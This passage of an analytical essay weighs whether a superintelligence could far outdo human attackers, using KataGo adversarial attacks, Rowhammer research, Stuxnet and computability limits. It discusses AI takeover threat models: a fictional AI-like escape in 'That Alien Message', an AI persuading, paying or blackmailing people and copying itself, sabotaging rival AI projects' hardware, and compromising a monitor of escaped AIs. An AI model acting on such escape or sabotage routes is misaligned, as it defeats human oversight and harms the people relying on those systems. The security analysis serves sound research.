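A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without a computer's help. By exploiting this one flaw, the expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones, whereas Shin, the best player in the world, had needed two extra stones against KataGo when playing ordinary Go.

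KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker soon won almost no games. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it then won 47 per cent of games against the improved program when the program searched 4,096 positions per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences more thoroughly. Against the KataGo of May 2024, which had trained on many more ring positions, a new attacker won 56 per cent of games, although KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The researchers also put a version of KataGo through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The last attacker still won 42 per cent of games at the same level of search, having used about a quarter of the defender's computation. They also built a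 program on a different type of neural network, in case the usual type was to blame, and it lost 78 per cent of its games. Another attacker found a new trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason.

The defences did make attacks require more computation, and one attacker that won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round defender at 512 positions per move won only 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any attack that stays the same takes little computation. *ResTNet* (2024), which describes a network of mixed design, also reports a large drop in the original attacker's success rate, from an average of 70.44 per cent. But nobody built a defence that held against an attacker who could train afresh. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a post about this research, suggests this is because rings are so rare when a program plays itself that it never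 gets enough examples to learn them well.

Both sides can use these results. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the flaw until an automated search found it. The large-gap view expects similar discoveries in other complicated systems. On the other hand, the weaker player won, and it did so by practising on an exact copy of its target, the kind of access that the engineering objection says attackers need. The results also make it harder to assume that a system with superhuman average performance has no blind spots that people could exploit.

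Defenders of the large-gap view can answer that KataGo is a narrow program that does not learn between games. A human who lost a ring of stones twice would start to watch for rings, and a superintelligence presumably would too. The answer is fair, but it rests on the definition of superintelligence rather than on any tested system.

### That Alien Message

In Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), humans are the superintelligence, with an average IQ of 140 by our standards. One day stars begin to flicker, one per second, each flicker carrying one bit. The message stops after about a month and a half, at 4,194,304 bits. People work out that it is a picture of a world with different physics from ours, and they study it for ten years before the next picture arrives. They learn from the second picture which theories were wrong, make a major correction after the third, and by the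 fifth can predict almost exactly what they will see.

The senders turn out to be rather dim aliens who are running our universe as a simulation. The humans learn the aliens' psychology and persuade them to provide an internet connection. They break into the aliens' computers, solve the aliens' equivalent of protein folding, and trick somebody into mixing vials that produce tiny machines. By then, three days have passed for the aliens since they began speaking to the humans, and half a billion years have passed for the humans.

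Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of the available evidence. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He accepts that a given amount of data limits what anyone can learn from it, since one more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. But he points out that a limit can be very high, as the limit on a supernova's power output is.

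However, the humans in the story have large advantages besides intelligence. They live through half a billion years in three days of the aliens' time, so they think about 60 billion times as fast. They have a whole civilisation to study each picture and a universe's worth of matter to compute with. They can also test their theories against each new picture, and later they read the aliens' physics papers and send instructions to the aliens' laboratories. A superintelligence on real hardware might have some of these advantages, but the story doesn't show how far it could get without them.

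The story is more convincing about physics than about computers. General laws leave traces almost everywhere, so a clever observer might infer them from an apple, but the apple contains no trace of which version of the booking program the clinic runs. Yudkowsky himself notes that a bit carries no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation. When the humans finally attack the aliens' network, the story describes it only as "trivial cracking whose only difficulty was an innocent-looking disguise", taking for granted the step that engineers dispute.

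### The chimp and the helicopter

A chimp in a tree might feel safe from humans because it can't imagine a ladder, a chainsaw or a helicopter. People who feel safe from a superintelligence may feel that way only because they can't imagine what it would do. Sceptics answer that the step from chimp to human may have been a one-off. They argue that humans can't build starships but can tell stories about them, so a superintelligence that built one would impress us, but it would be doing something we had already imagined.

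Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, set out this exchange in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (May 2025), and then tried to test the intuition. OpenAI's o3, then a new model, had a reputation for working out where photographs were taken. The journalist Kelsey Piper had shown it a picture of a California beach, and it had named the beach correctly. Alexander gave it one image from Google Street View and several old photographs of his own that had never been online. He removed the hidden data that cameras attach to pictures and flipped the images left to right.

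| Picture | True location | o3's first guess |
|---|---|---|
| A flat, featureless plain | Texas–New Mexico border | The right region, about 110 miles off |
| Rocks and the flag of an invented country | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep |
| A student's room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University, as a typical example |
| Blades of grass | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest |
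| Brown river water | The Mekong in Thailand | The Ganges in India |
| The house with the lawn | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

Some of the misses were impressive. The model correctly dated the student's room to between 2000 and 2007, and the Mekong was its fourth guess for a photo that was basically a brown rectangle. When Alexander told it the river photo was from 2008, the Mekong became its first guess, although it chose a spot more than a thousand miles away.

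Alexander concluded that o3 really was that good, but the experience "slightly calms my nerves". o3 seemed to use clues that people can understand, such as plants, rocks and the colour of the sky, and it could not locate pictures that gave it almost nothing to go on. But he also wondered whether any feat looks ordinary once it has happened. The evidence that o3 used ordinary clues also came largely from its own explanations, and Alexander found its explanation for the plain unsatisfying because it jumped to the right region too quickly.

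Alexander's readers got mixed results, which he collected in *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*. In the most thorough test, o3 identified a particular resort in Costa Rica but placed a scene from Illinois in Japan, 10,500 kilometres away. The tester noticed that o3 did best on places that tourists often photograph. This fits Alexander's own results, since far more people photograph the trail to Everest than a house in Michigan. Another reader argued that OpenAI had probably trained o3 on exactly this kind of task, in which case its performance is weak evidence about general intelligence.

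The best human players are also remarkably good at GeoGuessr, a game of locating Street View images. Trevor Rainbolt, who is famous for playing it, has correctly placed a photograph of nothing but blue sky. Willison reports in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* that Sam Patterson, another strong player, lost only narrowly to o3 over five rounds. Alexander thought the images in that match were too easy for a proper comparison. But he wrote that if Rainbolt's skill is what it appears to be, Rainbolt is as far beyond the rest of us as a helicopter engineer is beyond a chimp.

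*Intelligence Is Not Magic* uses such people to argue that if humans can already do things that look like magic, an AI could do much more. Its other examples include Stephen Wiltshire, who drew a detailed panorama of New York after 20 minutes in a helicopter, and Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, who ran a drug empire from prison. Commenters replied that practice explains most of these feats, as Rainbolt says of his own, and that Guzmán had money, connections and a brother outside prison.

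The photograph test is good evidence that people misjudge what is possible, but weak evidence about abilities as far beyond us as building a helicopter is beyond a chimp. A system at roughly the level of the best humans can't show what lies far above that level. The chimp comparison has the same weakness as the air conditioner example. For nearly all of human history, people couldn't have foreseen a helicopter either, though their brains were much like those of its inventors. Some of the gap between the chimp and the pilot comes from intelligence, but a great deal comes from accumulated knowledge, metalworking and fuel.

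### The genius and the cat

In *Superintelligence*, a 2016 talk published on his site Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski used an analogy to argue that being far more intelligent doesn't guarantee control. Suppose the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, wanted to get his cat into a carrier. He could study the cat for years, but if it didn't want to go in, he could do nothing. Cegłowski argued that an AI on a server would be in a similar position, because it has no body and has to talk people into helping. Einstein, who was strong, would have done better, but only by using force, and the cat might still have put up a good fight. Groups of people can fail too, as Australia did in the 1930s when it sent soldiers with machine guns against its emus and the birds scattered and got away.

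The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) that an AI needing a cat in a carrier could hire someone online to put it there. With an internet connection, it could also trade shares, make phone calls, rent computers and copy itself. Einstein could have got the cat in without force, given enough time to train it with rewards. People are easier to influence than cats, since words alone are enough to persuade, pay or blackmail them.

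As for the emus, MIRI argues that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. Humans used to fight rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. This argument is persuasive for long conflicts, but less so for a single attack on a computer, where a failed attempt may alert the owner, who then fixes the flaw or disconnects the machine. The number of attempts the stronger side gets depends on the situation, as does whether it has an internet connection, which MIRI's reply assumes it does.

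Cegłowski's cat is also an odd stand-in for a computer. A cat has wishes of its own, whereas a processor will carry out any valid instruction that reaches it, whoever wrote it. The hard part is getting the instruction there, so the comparison illustrates the need for access but is a poor guide to how a computer behaves once someone has it.

### From a possible gap to its size

One example is enough to prove that something can happen. Chess engines beat grandmasters almost every time, and a search with no general skill at Go found a flaw that the game's experts had missed. Anyone who claims that no mind could far surpass human specialists, or that experts would have noticed any serious flaw by now, has to account for these cases.

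The size of the gap varies greatly from one field to another. In tic-tac-toe, a superintelligence would have no advantage over a careful child. In Go, the gap between the best human and KataGo was about two stones and some extra time, until someone found the ring trick and humans used it to beat KataGo. Analyzing tic-tac-toe would not have predicted either result in Go, and neither result predicts how a superintelligence would fare against a bank's servers or a factory's controllers. Judging that requires studying how attacks on such machines succeed and fail.

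## The objection from engineering practice

Both sides cite Rowhammer, which lets a program change neighbouring memory cells just by reading its own. Engineers point out that many other conditions must hold before an attacker gains anything from this, and that intelligence does not create most of them.

### How reading memory can change it

A computer's main memory stores each bit in a cell made of a capacitor, which holds a small electric charge, and a transistor, which acts as a switch. A charged cell stands for one digit and an empty cell for the other. The charge leaks away, so the computer has to refresh every cell, typically every 64 milliseconds, by reading it and writing the same value back. The cells are arranged in rows, and the chip has to open a whole row to read any cell in it.

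Opening a row drains a little charge from the rows beside it. The next refresh normally restores that charge, but if a program makes the chip open the same row often enough between two refreshes, a neighbouring cell can lose so much charge that its bit flips. *The RowHammer Problem and Other Issues We May Face* (2017) attributes this to manufacturers packing cells more tightly, which makes the cells interfere with one another more. On some recent chips about 10,000 openings are enough, according to Mutlu (2023), in *Retrospective*. At roughly 50 billionths of a second each, these would take half a millisecond, less than a hundredth of the time between refreshes.

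Yoongu Kim, Onur Mutlu and colleagues published the first detailed study in June 2014. They had built equipment that controlled memory chips directly, to find out what goes wrong as cells shrink. They also knew that flash memory, the kind in USB drives, suffered from a similar disturbance. Some people in the chip industry knew about the problem by 2012, but nobody had published thorough measurements. *RowHammer* (2016), a summary of the study, reports that the team tested 129 memory modules from three manufacturers and found errors in 110, the oldest from 2010. One conference rejected the 2014 paper, and two of the six reviewers at the next one wanted to reject it too. In 2015 researchers at Google published the first exploit based on these errors.

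### What an attacker needs

In 2022 anonymousaisafety, a commenter on the forum LessWrong who reports a career in hardware and software systems, listed the conditions for a successful Rowhammer attack. The attacker has to know the target's exact hardware and software, including the operating system, as well as which bit in memory to change and where it is. The target has to run the attacker's code uninterrupted for minutes to days. It must not repair its memory quickly or have redundant computers that check one another's results, and it has to keep running while bits in its memory change more or less at random.

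Suppose an attacker wants to use Rowhammer to change the 0 that marks a patient in the clinic's booking program into a number that marks a member of staff. They need to run their own program on the clinic's computer, know where this version of the booking program keeps the number, and get it into a memory row next to one they can read. The cell also has to be weak enough to flip. If a different bit flips instead, the clinic may lose an appointment, or the computer may crash.

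The commenter wrote that an attack is viable "if and only if" all the conditions hold. Research since then supports some of them better than others.

Getting exact knowledge of the hardware is a real obstacle. Computers spread consecutive addresses over different parts of the memory to work faster. Manufacturers don't publish the rule for this, so a program can't look up which addresses are physical neighbours. In *FLIPPYRAM*, Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues (2026) measured how often software can work this out automatically. They gave volunteers a package with five tools for recovering the layout and seven for flipping bits, and collected 1,006 sets of results from 822 computers. The layout tools succeeded in 45 per cent of the sets, and bits flipped in 12.5 per cent. Earlier studies, mostly of a few dozen laptops or memory modules, had reported between 18 and 100 per cent.

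An attacker might do worse than 12.5 per cent, because the package used memory settings that an ordinary program usually can't obtain and the researchers counted every flipped bit, whether or not an attacker could use it. Better tools might raise the figure, since the package lacked the first tool that works well with AMD processors. It found flips in only 3 of 224 sets of results from AMD machines, compared with 123 of 777 from Intel machines. Heckel and colleagues think a share of 10 to 20 per cent is enough for attackers to consider the method, and that improved techniques might raise it to between 20 and 40 per cent.

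The attack also takes time, but often only about as much as the lower end of the commenter's range. In the same study, the average wait for the first flipped bit ranged from almost nothing to about two hours, depending on the configuration, though one machine took more than ten hours. SecurityWeek reports that researchers from ETH Zurich and Google took full control of computers with DDR5, a recent generation of memory, in less than two minutes. Their attack, Phoenix, worked on 15 devices from SK Hynix, the largest manufacturer. The researchers first had to work out the chips' undocumented defences, which have far fewer blind spots than those of the previous generation, according to *Phoenix* (Meyer, Jattke and colleagues, 2026).

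Memory repair has proved weaker protection than many people had hoped. Error-correcting memory, which is common in servers, stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair one flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two. *ECC.fail* (Yarom, Genkin and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the first complete Rowhammer attack on servers with error-correcting DDR4 memory. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then defeated error correction on an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU), although Nvidia had recommended it as the main defence. Neither attack was on the kind of machine the commenter had in mind, a small one that sweeps through its whole memory and fixes errors before they can build up.

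The danger of a crash is still real. With error correction on, the attack by Lin and colleagues caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each time, the GPU became unusable until somebody reset it, and on a cloud service recovery can take up to 20 minutes. An owner would probably investigate such frequent failures. The researchers did gain privileges they should not have had, but on a GPU they could restart as often as they liked.

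Some conditions sound more restrictive than they are. In 2026 two teams used flipped bits in a GPU's memory to take over the whole computer. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, notes that this required a memory protection to be off, which is the default. Lin and colleagues later assumed the protection was on. So "if and only if" was too strong. The list describes what attackers needed in 2022, and researchers have since found ways around parts of it.

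### What the attacker can control

The need to get code onto the target has changed much less. In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers ran a program on the machine they attacked. The commenter discusses one exception, an attack called Nethammer that flips bits by sending a computer large amounts of network traffic. The sender can't choose which bits flip, so the effect on the target is much like that of strong radiation. A network switch that limits the traffic would prevent the attack.

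The most general part of the engineering objection is a question that anonymousaisafety says anyone judging a system's security should ask: "what can the attacker control?" If the answer is nothing, the system isn't vulnerable, however many flaws it has and however intelligent the attacker is. A superintelligence limited to what a patient can do could not use the flaw in the clinic's back-office program, which accepts names only from the staff. It would have to persuade the staff to type in a long name or find another way in, and either would require control over something else.

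The obvious reply is that most machines worth attacking do let outsiders control something. Web browsers run code from every site their users visit, and *Rowhammer in the Wild*, a CCC talk reviewing research from 2025, reports that Rowhammer attacks through the browser are possible again. Cloud companies let customers run their own programs on rented computers. Banks, hospitals and AI companies have to accept complicated input from strangers.

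The commenter largely agrees, and says that consumer machines are vulnerable because their buyers want speed and convenience, while the designers of a satellite can leave out the browser and keep the program in read-only memory. Another participant asks about a system that watches the internet for an AI that has escaped human control, since such a system would have to read whatever the AI sent. The commenter accepts that an attacker might take over the computers that read the traffic, and proposes limiting what those computers could then do. The objection is therefore strong for machines with one fixed job, but much weaker for the general-purpose computers that hold most of the world's money and data.

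### Who gains from alarming results

The commenter also claims dozens of hardware vulnerabilities exist mainly to lengthen researchers' publication lists. In a later discussion, another LessWrong commenter added that when an exploit fails, journalists have no story and researchers don't get paid. Nobody writes about the computers that attackers left alone either. People who follow the news will therefore think computers are easier to break into than they are. The quiz show in Yudkowsky and Soares's book draws on the same literature.

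Some researchers in this field have made similar criticisms. *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks* (Heckel, Weissteiner et al., 2025) examined 32 papers with 48 experiments and identified six threats to their validity. These include small samples, unrealistic scenarios and attackers with more power than real ones would have. Worn or old memory can also distort the results.

Manufacturers have the opposite incentive. They described their DDR4 chips as free of Rowhammer until Mutlu's group and others got past the new defences in 2020. Two major memory makers published papers describing their own solutions only nine years after the original study. An outsider should probably distrust both a researcher's account of how practical an attack is and a vendor's account of how well its chips are protected. Researchers' incentives are a good reason to doubt that an attack would work widely, but not that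 it worked in the experiment.

### No known use outside laboratories

In 2022 anonymousaisafety wrote that dozens of researchers had reproduced Rowhammer in the eight years since its discovery, but there were no known attacks in the wild. Three years later, Heckel and colleagues still knew of no case outside academia. In February 2026 the FLIPPYRAM study discussed Rowhammer only as something attackers might consider using.

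Rowhammer is probably not very convenient, since criminals and spies have apparently ignored it for so long. But they may have ignored it because they had easier methods. The commenter says that researchers keep publishing elaborate attacks while real attackers leave infected USB drives for people to plug in, or get them to download malicious software. Somebody who can do that has no need for Rowhammer, so we can't tell from the record how well it would work for an attacker without easier options. Some uses may also have gone unnoticed, since a flipped bit can look like an ordinary memory fault.

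This reply creates a problem for the large-gap view. If easy methods are enough for human attackers, they would usually be enough for a superintelligence too, so it would seldom need an attack that humans could not imagine. Advocates could not then cite its break-ins as evidence of an understanding beyond ours.

### The October 2026 research on AI hardware

In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium, working with Nvidia, showed how someone could change an AI model's answers by tampering with the machine that runs it. Lyngaas (2026) reported the research for CNN in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. 何 (2026) describes two demonstrations in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*. In one, the researchers changed a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and the model then gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan.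 In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Such an attack takes less than a minute, and the user doesn't notice it.

The CNN headline leaves out the main condition, which is that the attacker must already control a powerful part of the system. *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's report, which says that "a sufficiently privileged component" can alter a model after the usual checks on it have finished. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes the host computer that runs the model as the easiest part to target. An Nvidia spokesperson told reporters that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory protections block this route.

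Eclypsium also has something to sell, since the website that carries its *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) advertises protection for AI infrastructure. The LessWrong commenters' suspicions therefore apply here too, but two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings, and Nvidia had a commercial reason not to help exaggerate them.

These demonstrations show how much an attacker can do after getting in. A model's weights are just numbers in memory, like the clinic's record of who is on the staff. The demonstrations did not use Rowhammer, so they are consistent with the claim that nobody has used it outside a laboratory.

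In 2025 a team at the University of Toronto also used Rowhammer on an AI model, reducing its accuracy from 80 per cent to less than 1 per cent by flipping bits in a GPU's memory (The Hacker News, 2025). Nvidia responded that the risk varies with the memory device, the platform and its settings. Making a model useless is easier than making it give one particular wrong answer, since there are many ways to ruin a model and few that produce the error an attacker wants.

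### What the makers of Stuxnet had to know

Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself between computers) discovered in 2010, is the best-known example of software destroying machinery. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant by making them spin at speeds they could not withstand. The plant's network had no internet connection, so the worm probably arrived on a USB drive that somebody plugged in.

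Stuxnet's makers, whom press reports identified as the United States and Israel, had to know not only how to break into a Windows computer but also which industrial controllers the plant used, which devices drove its centrifuges, and what those centrifuges could endure. The worm infected many computers around the world but did damage only where it found the right equipment. According to press reports, Israel had centrifuges of the same type to test it on. Even with two states behind it, the worm destroyed only about 10 per cent of Iran's centrifuges, by the estimate that anonymousaisafety cites.

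The commenter brought up Stuxnet in reply to a suggestion that an AI might spend a month finding bugs and then release something similar to destroy the hardware of every competing AI project. Centrifuges can tear themselves apart because they spin about a thousand times a second, but a GPU has no comparable weakness. The video game *New World* reportedly ruined some expensive graphics cards, but the fault was in fewer than 1 per cent of the cards of one model from one company. An attacker would need another method for all the other cards and could not reach spares in storage.

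This is a persuasive argument against quick, complete sabotage, but it does less to show that the need for exact knowledge protects a target. The makers of Stuxnet got the knowledge they needed and damaged a secret plant with no internet connection. They could not have worked out by reasoning alone which motor drives Iran had bought, and presumably learned it by spying. A superintelligence could also spy, by breaking into suppliers' computers or paying people for documents. These methods take time and risk discovery, but human intelligence services can already use them.

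### Whether understanding can replace attempts

Advocates of the large-gap view can also reply that a better reasoner would need fewer attempts. Rowhammer research offers some evidence for this. The first attack on the Nvidia A6000 GPU flipped 16 bits per gigabyte of memory. Lin and colleagues flipped 114,488 per gigabyte on the same model, about 7,000 times as many. On the A5000, their rate was about 23,500 times that of the first attack.

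The researchers got more flips because they had learned how Nvidia's GPUs combine requests for memory and when the memory's built-in defence acts, not because the A6000 had since become weaker. Earlier teams had assumed that the defence acted far more often than it does. With so many more flips, an attacker is much more likely to get a useful one, so an advantage that looks like luck can come partly from knowledge.

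But this knowledge took experiments on GPUs as well as theory. Anyone can buy or rent an A6000, so a superintelligence could practise on one without the target's owner knowing, much as the programs that beat KataGo trained against a copy of it. It would still have to find the weak cells on the target itself, because they differ from chip to chip. That search takes time, and the machine may crash during it. Practising on a copy is also impossible when the target is a custom machine that nobody sells.

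More research doesn't always make attacks stronger, either. *ρHammer* (2025) remarks that Rowhammer attacks don't seem to have become more potent over time, although people had expected them to. Memory has become denser, which helps attackers, but manufacturers have studied the published attacks and improved their defences. The later results on GPUs go against this trend, perhaps because researchers had been working on GPUs for only about a year.

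### Habryka's proposed test

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has proposed gathering some evidence on this question by studying how hard it would have been for AI systems to discover and use past hardware vulnerabilities, such as Rowhammer, Spectre and Meltdown, if humans had not found them first. Spectre and Meltdown, which researchers made public in 2018, exploit the way processors save time by predicting which instructions they will need and starting on them early. A wrong prediction can leave traces that reveal secret data through a side channel. Habryka expects the analysis to be difficult but thinks the answer might turn out to be obvious.

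The main difficulty is that AI models' training data already includes descriptions of these flaws, so a model that "discovers" Rowhammer today may only be repeating them. Habryka suggested using models trained before a vulnerability became public, but another participant pointed out that the famous ones are older than modern language models. Researchers might use less famous vulnerabilities instead, though the training data could include those too. They could also train a new model only on text from before 2012, but it would have much less training data, and accidentally including even one later document could invalidate the test.

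Participants also disagreed about what the test would find. One suspected that AI could do this work fairly easily if given detailed descriptions of existing hardware and its bugs. Another thought that discovering such flaws requires reasoning from first principles rather than searching for patterns in processor data, and that writing the exploit would be the easier part for anyone who had read a paragraph describing the flaw.

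The history of these discoveries partly supports both sides. Before 2012, a good reasoner could have suspected Rowhammer from public knowledge, because memory cells were shrinking and flash memory already had a similar problem, but only measurements could show how widespread it was. Spectre and Meltdown depend more on the logic of a processor's design, and processors had been executing instructions speculatively for about two decades before anyone published the danger. Several groups then found the flaws independently at about the same time, which suggests that people had become able to find them. However, the long delay suggests that human experts can overlook a serious flaw for many years.

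Nobody appears to have published the test that Habryka proposed. Previously unknown flaws avoid the problem of memory, since a model can't have read about them. Reports in October 2026 described OpenAI agents using an unintended property of a processor. To settle much of the dispute, however, a test would have to record whether an AI found a flaw, limit its access to the machine, and count its experiments, since the engineering objection is that an attacker needs both access and experiments.

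## The objection from limits on computation, information and experiment

According to the limits objection, a superintelligence with full access to a machine and as much time as it liked still could not learn some facts about it, because no reasoner could. Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, lists many such limits, from theorems of logic to the speed of light, and writes that none of them "is surpassable by adding intelligence". Raye also thinks intelligence could go far beyond the human level, so the list is not an argument that a superintelligence would be only slightly better than we are. The open question is whether the limits would stop it from doing anything that an attacker needs to do.

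### No method can check every program

Nobody can write a program that reads every other program and correctly reports whether it can ever do something bad, though security engineers would find one useful. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to work out, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

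Turing's argument starts from the assumption that someone has written such a program, H. A programmer could then use H to build another program, D. Given the text of any program, D runs H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite of what H predicts. When D is given its own text, it runs for ever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run for ever. H is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

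In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost every question about what programs do. By Rice's theorem, no method can tell correctly, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour (not of text) that some programs have and others lack.

The proof turns each such question into the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever grants someone staff privileges. To find out whether some program P stops, write a new program that runs P, throws away whatever P produces, and then grants the privileges. If P stops, the new program grants them. If P runs for ever, the new program never gets that far. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same trick works for other properties, with a different last step. (If a program that runs for ever and does nothing already has the property, use the opposite property.)

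Raye infers that a superintelligence trying to predict another program is "reduced to simulation", but this is too strong. The theorem rules out a single method that works on all programs, but some programs can be predicted without running them, such as one that prints "hello" and then stops. Simulation doesn't get around the theorem either, because running a program for a year without seeing it stop doesn't show whether it will stop tomorrow.

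Rice's theorem is also a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. A defender who wants to show that a program is safe has to rule out every bad input. An attacker needs only one, and can confirm it by running the program. At the clinic, a name with 21 letters is enough, and the attacker doesn't need to know what the booking program does with other names. The theorem is therefore a weak argument for limits on a superintelligent attacker, but a much better argument that even a superintelligence could not certify every program.

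Strictly speaking, the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle someone could run a program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, after which it would repeat itself for ever. In practice, the obstacle is the number of states. Even one kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits and therefore 2^8192 possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

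### Too many cases to test

Greater intelligence does not reduce the number of cases an exhaustive test must cover. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers, such as a processor's instruction for adding them, has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At 10^18 tests a second, testing them all would take about 10^13 years, almost 800 times the age of the universe. A computer a million times faster would still need ten million years, and 20 more bits of input would cancel that improvement.

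However, nobody has to go through the list. A simple adding circuit works one column at a time, as children do on paper. It has 64 identical stages, and each takes one binary digit from each number and a carry from the column before, which makes only eight possible cases. In a few minutes with a pencil, an engineer can check those eight cases and check that each stage passes its carry to the next, which proves that the circuit adds correctly for all 3.4 × 10^38 inputs.

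Finding a flaw can be just as quick. A programmer who reads the line of code in the clinic's booking program and checks how much room there is for the name could find the flaw in seconds. A tester who tried every possible name, starting with the shortest, would have to get through about 2 × 10^28 names of up to 20 letters before reaching the first one that is too long. At 10^18 tests a second, that would take more than 650 years.

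Reasoning can even settle infinitely many cases. The Riemann hypothesis states that the infinitely many non-trivial zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. Testing zeros one by one could have refuted it but never proved it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a generalised version. The computer-checked proof has 17.4 million lines, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

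A shortcut through the cases has to exist, though, and someone has to find it. The adding circuit has one because its designers built it from identical stages. A badly organised program with a million special cases may have none much shorter than the program itself. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems in mathematics, but Fortnow (2026) points out in *Open No More* that AI solved under 10 per cent of the problems it was given. That percentage doesn't carry over to computer programs, but even a very strong reasoner can fail to find a shortcut.

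### P versus NP

P versus NP is, roughly, the question of whether a shortcut always exists. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while the exponential 2^n is about 10^30.

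*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group almost instantly by looking at its 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, in that a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all.

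Finding exploits is also an NP problem for a given program with limits on input length and running time, since anyone can check a proposed exploit by running it. If P = NP and the algorithm for solving NP problems were fast in practice, a computer could find such an exploit or show that none existed, so defenders would gain as much as attackers. But the same algorithm could also break most of the encryption that protects computers today, and attackers might well use it before defenders had replaced that encryption.

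If P ≠ NP, no method solves all of these problems quickly, and Raye writes that this would hold for every possible reasoner. But this limit concerns the hardest cases, so the flaw in a particular program might still be easy to find, and a particular cipher easy to break. Fortnow points out that if P = NP, the method could be too slow for anyone to use, and that if P ≠ NP, software might still work well on the problems people care about. We therefore could not tell from either answer how well a superintelligence would do against a given machine.

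The P versus NP question was still open on 3 December 2026. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in their lifetime. In June, Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) that a proof must exclude every possible fast method, including methods that do no searching. A commenter replied that Turing excluded infinitely many methods for the halting problem with a simple proof. Another answered that Turing's result places no limit on time, which makes it much easier to prove. In late November, after AI systems had proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) of feeling for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result provides no technique for P versus NP.

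AI has already disproved another supposed limit on computation, the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing "true" or "false" for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. Engineers often translate questions about circuits and programs into this form. According to the hypothesis, every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than 0. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted this with a method whose exponent grows like n log log n/√(log n), slightly slower than n. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, researchers had derived many other hardness results from the hypothesis, and all of them now lack that support, though some may still be true.

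This is a problem for anyone who treats a widely believed conjecture as a limit on all reasoners. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that his confidence in P ≠ NP itself fell from 97 to 95 per cent, and that the proof of VP ≠ VNP brought it back only to 96. But the refutation doesn't help anyone break into a computer. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new method is no better than trying every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The programs engineers use for 3-SAT take a different approach, which has no such guarantee for the worst case but often works very well. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new method will never beat that approach.

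### Facts that nobody can deduce

Limits on computation restrict what a reasoner can work out from the facts it has, but it may also lack the facts. Suppose the maker of the clinic's computer switched to a revised chip halfway through production and never mentioned it in the manual. Both chips are consistent with the laws of physics, so even a perfect physicist could not deduce which one is in the machine. Nor could the physicist deduce the clinic's settings and passwords.

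Missing information has a size, which people measure in bits. One bit settles a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If there are eight possible revisions of the chip and all are equally likely, the attacker lacks three bits, since 2³ = 8. In general, if the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the missing information is

H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

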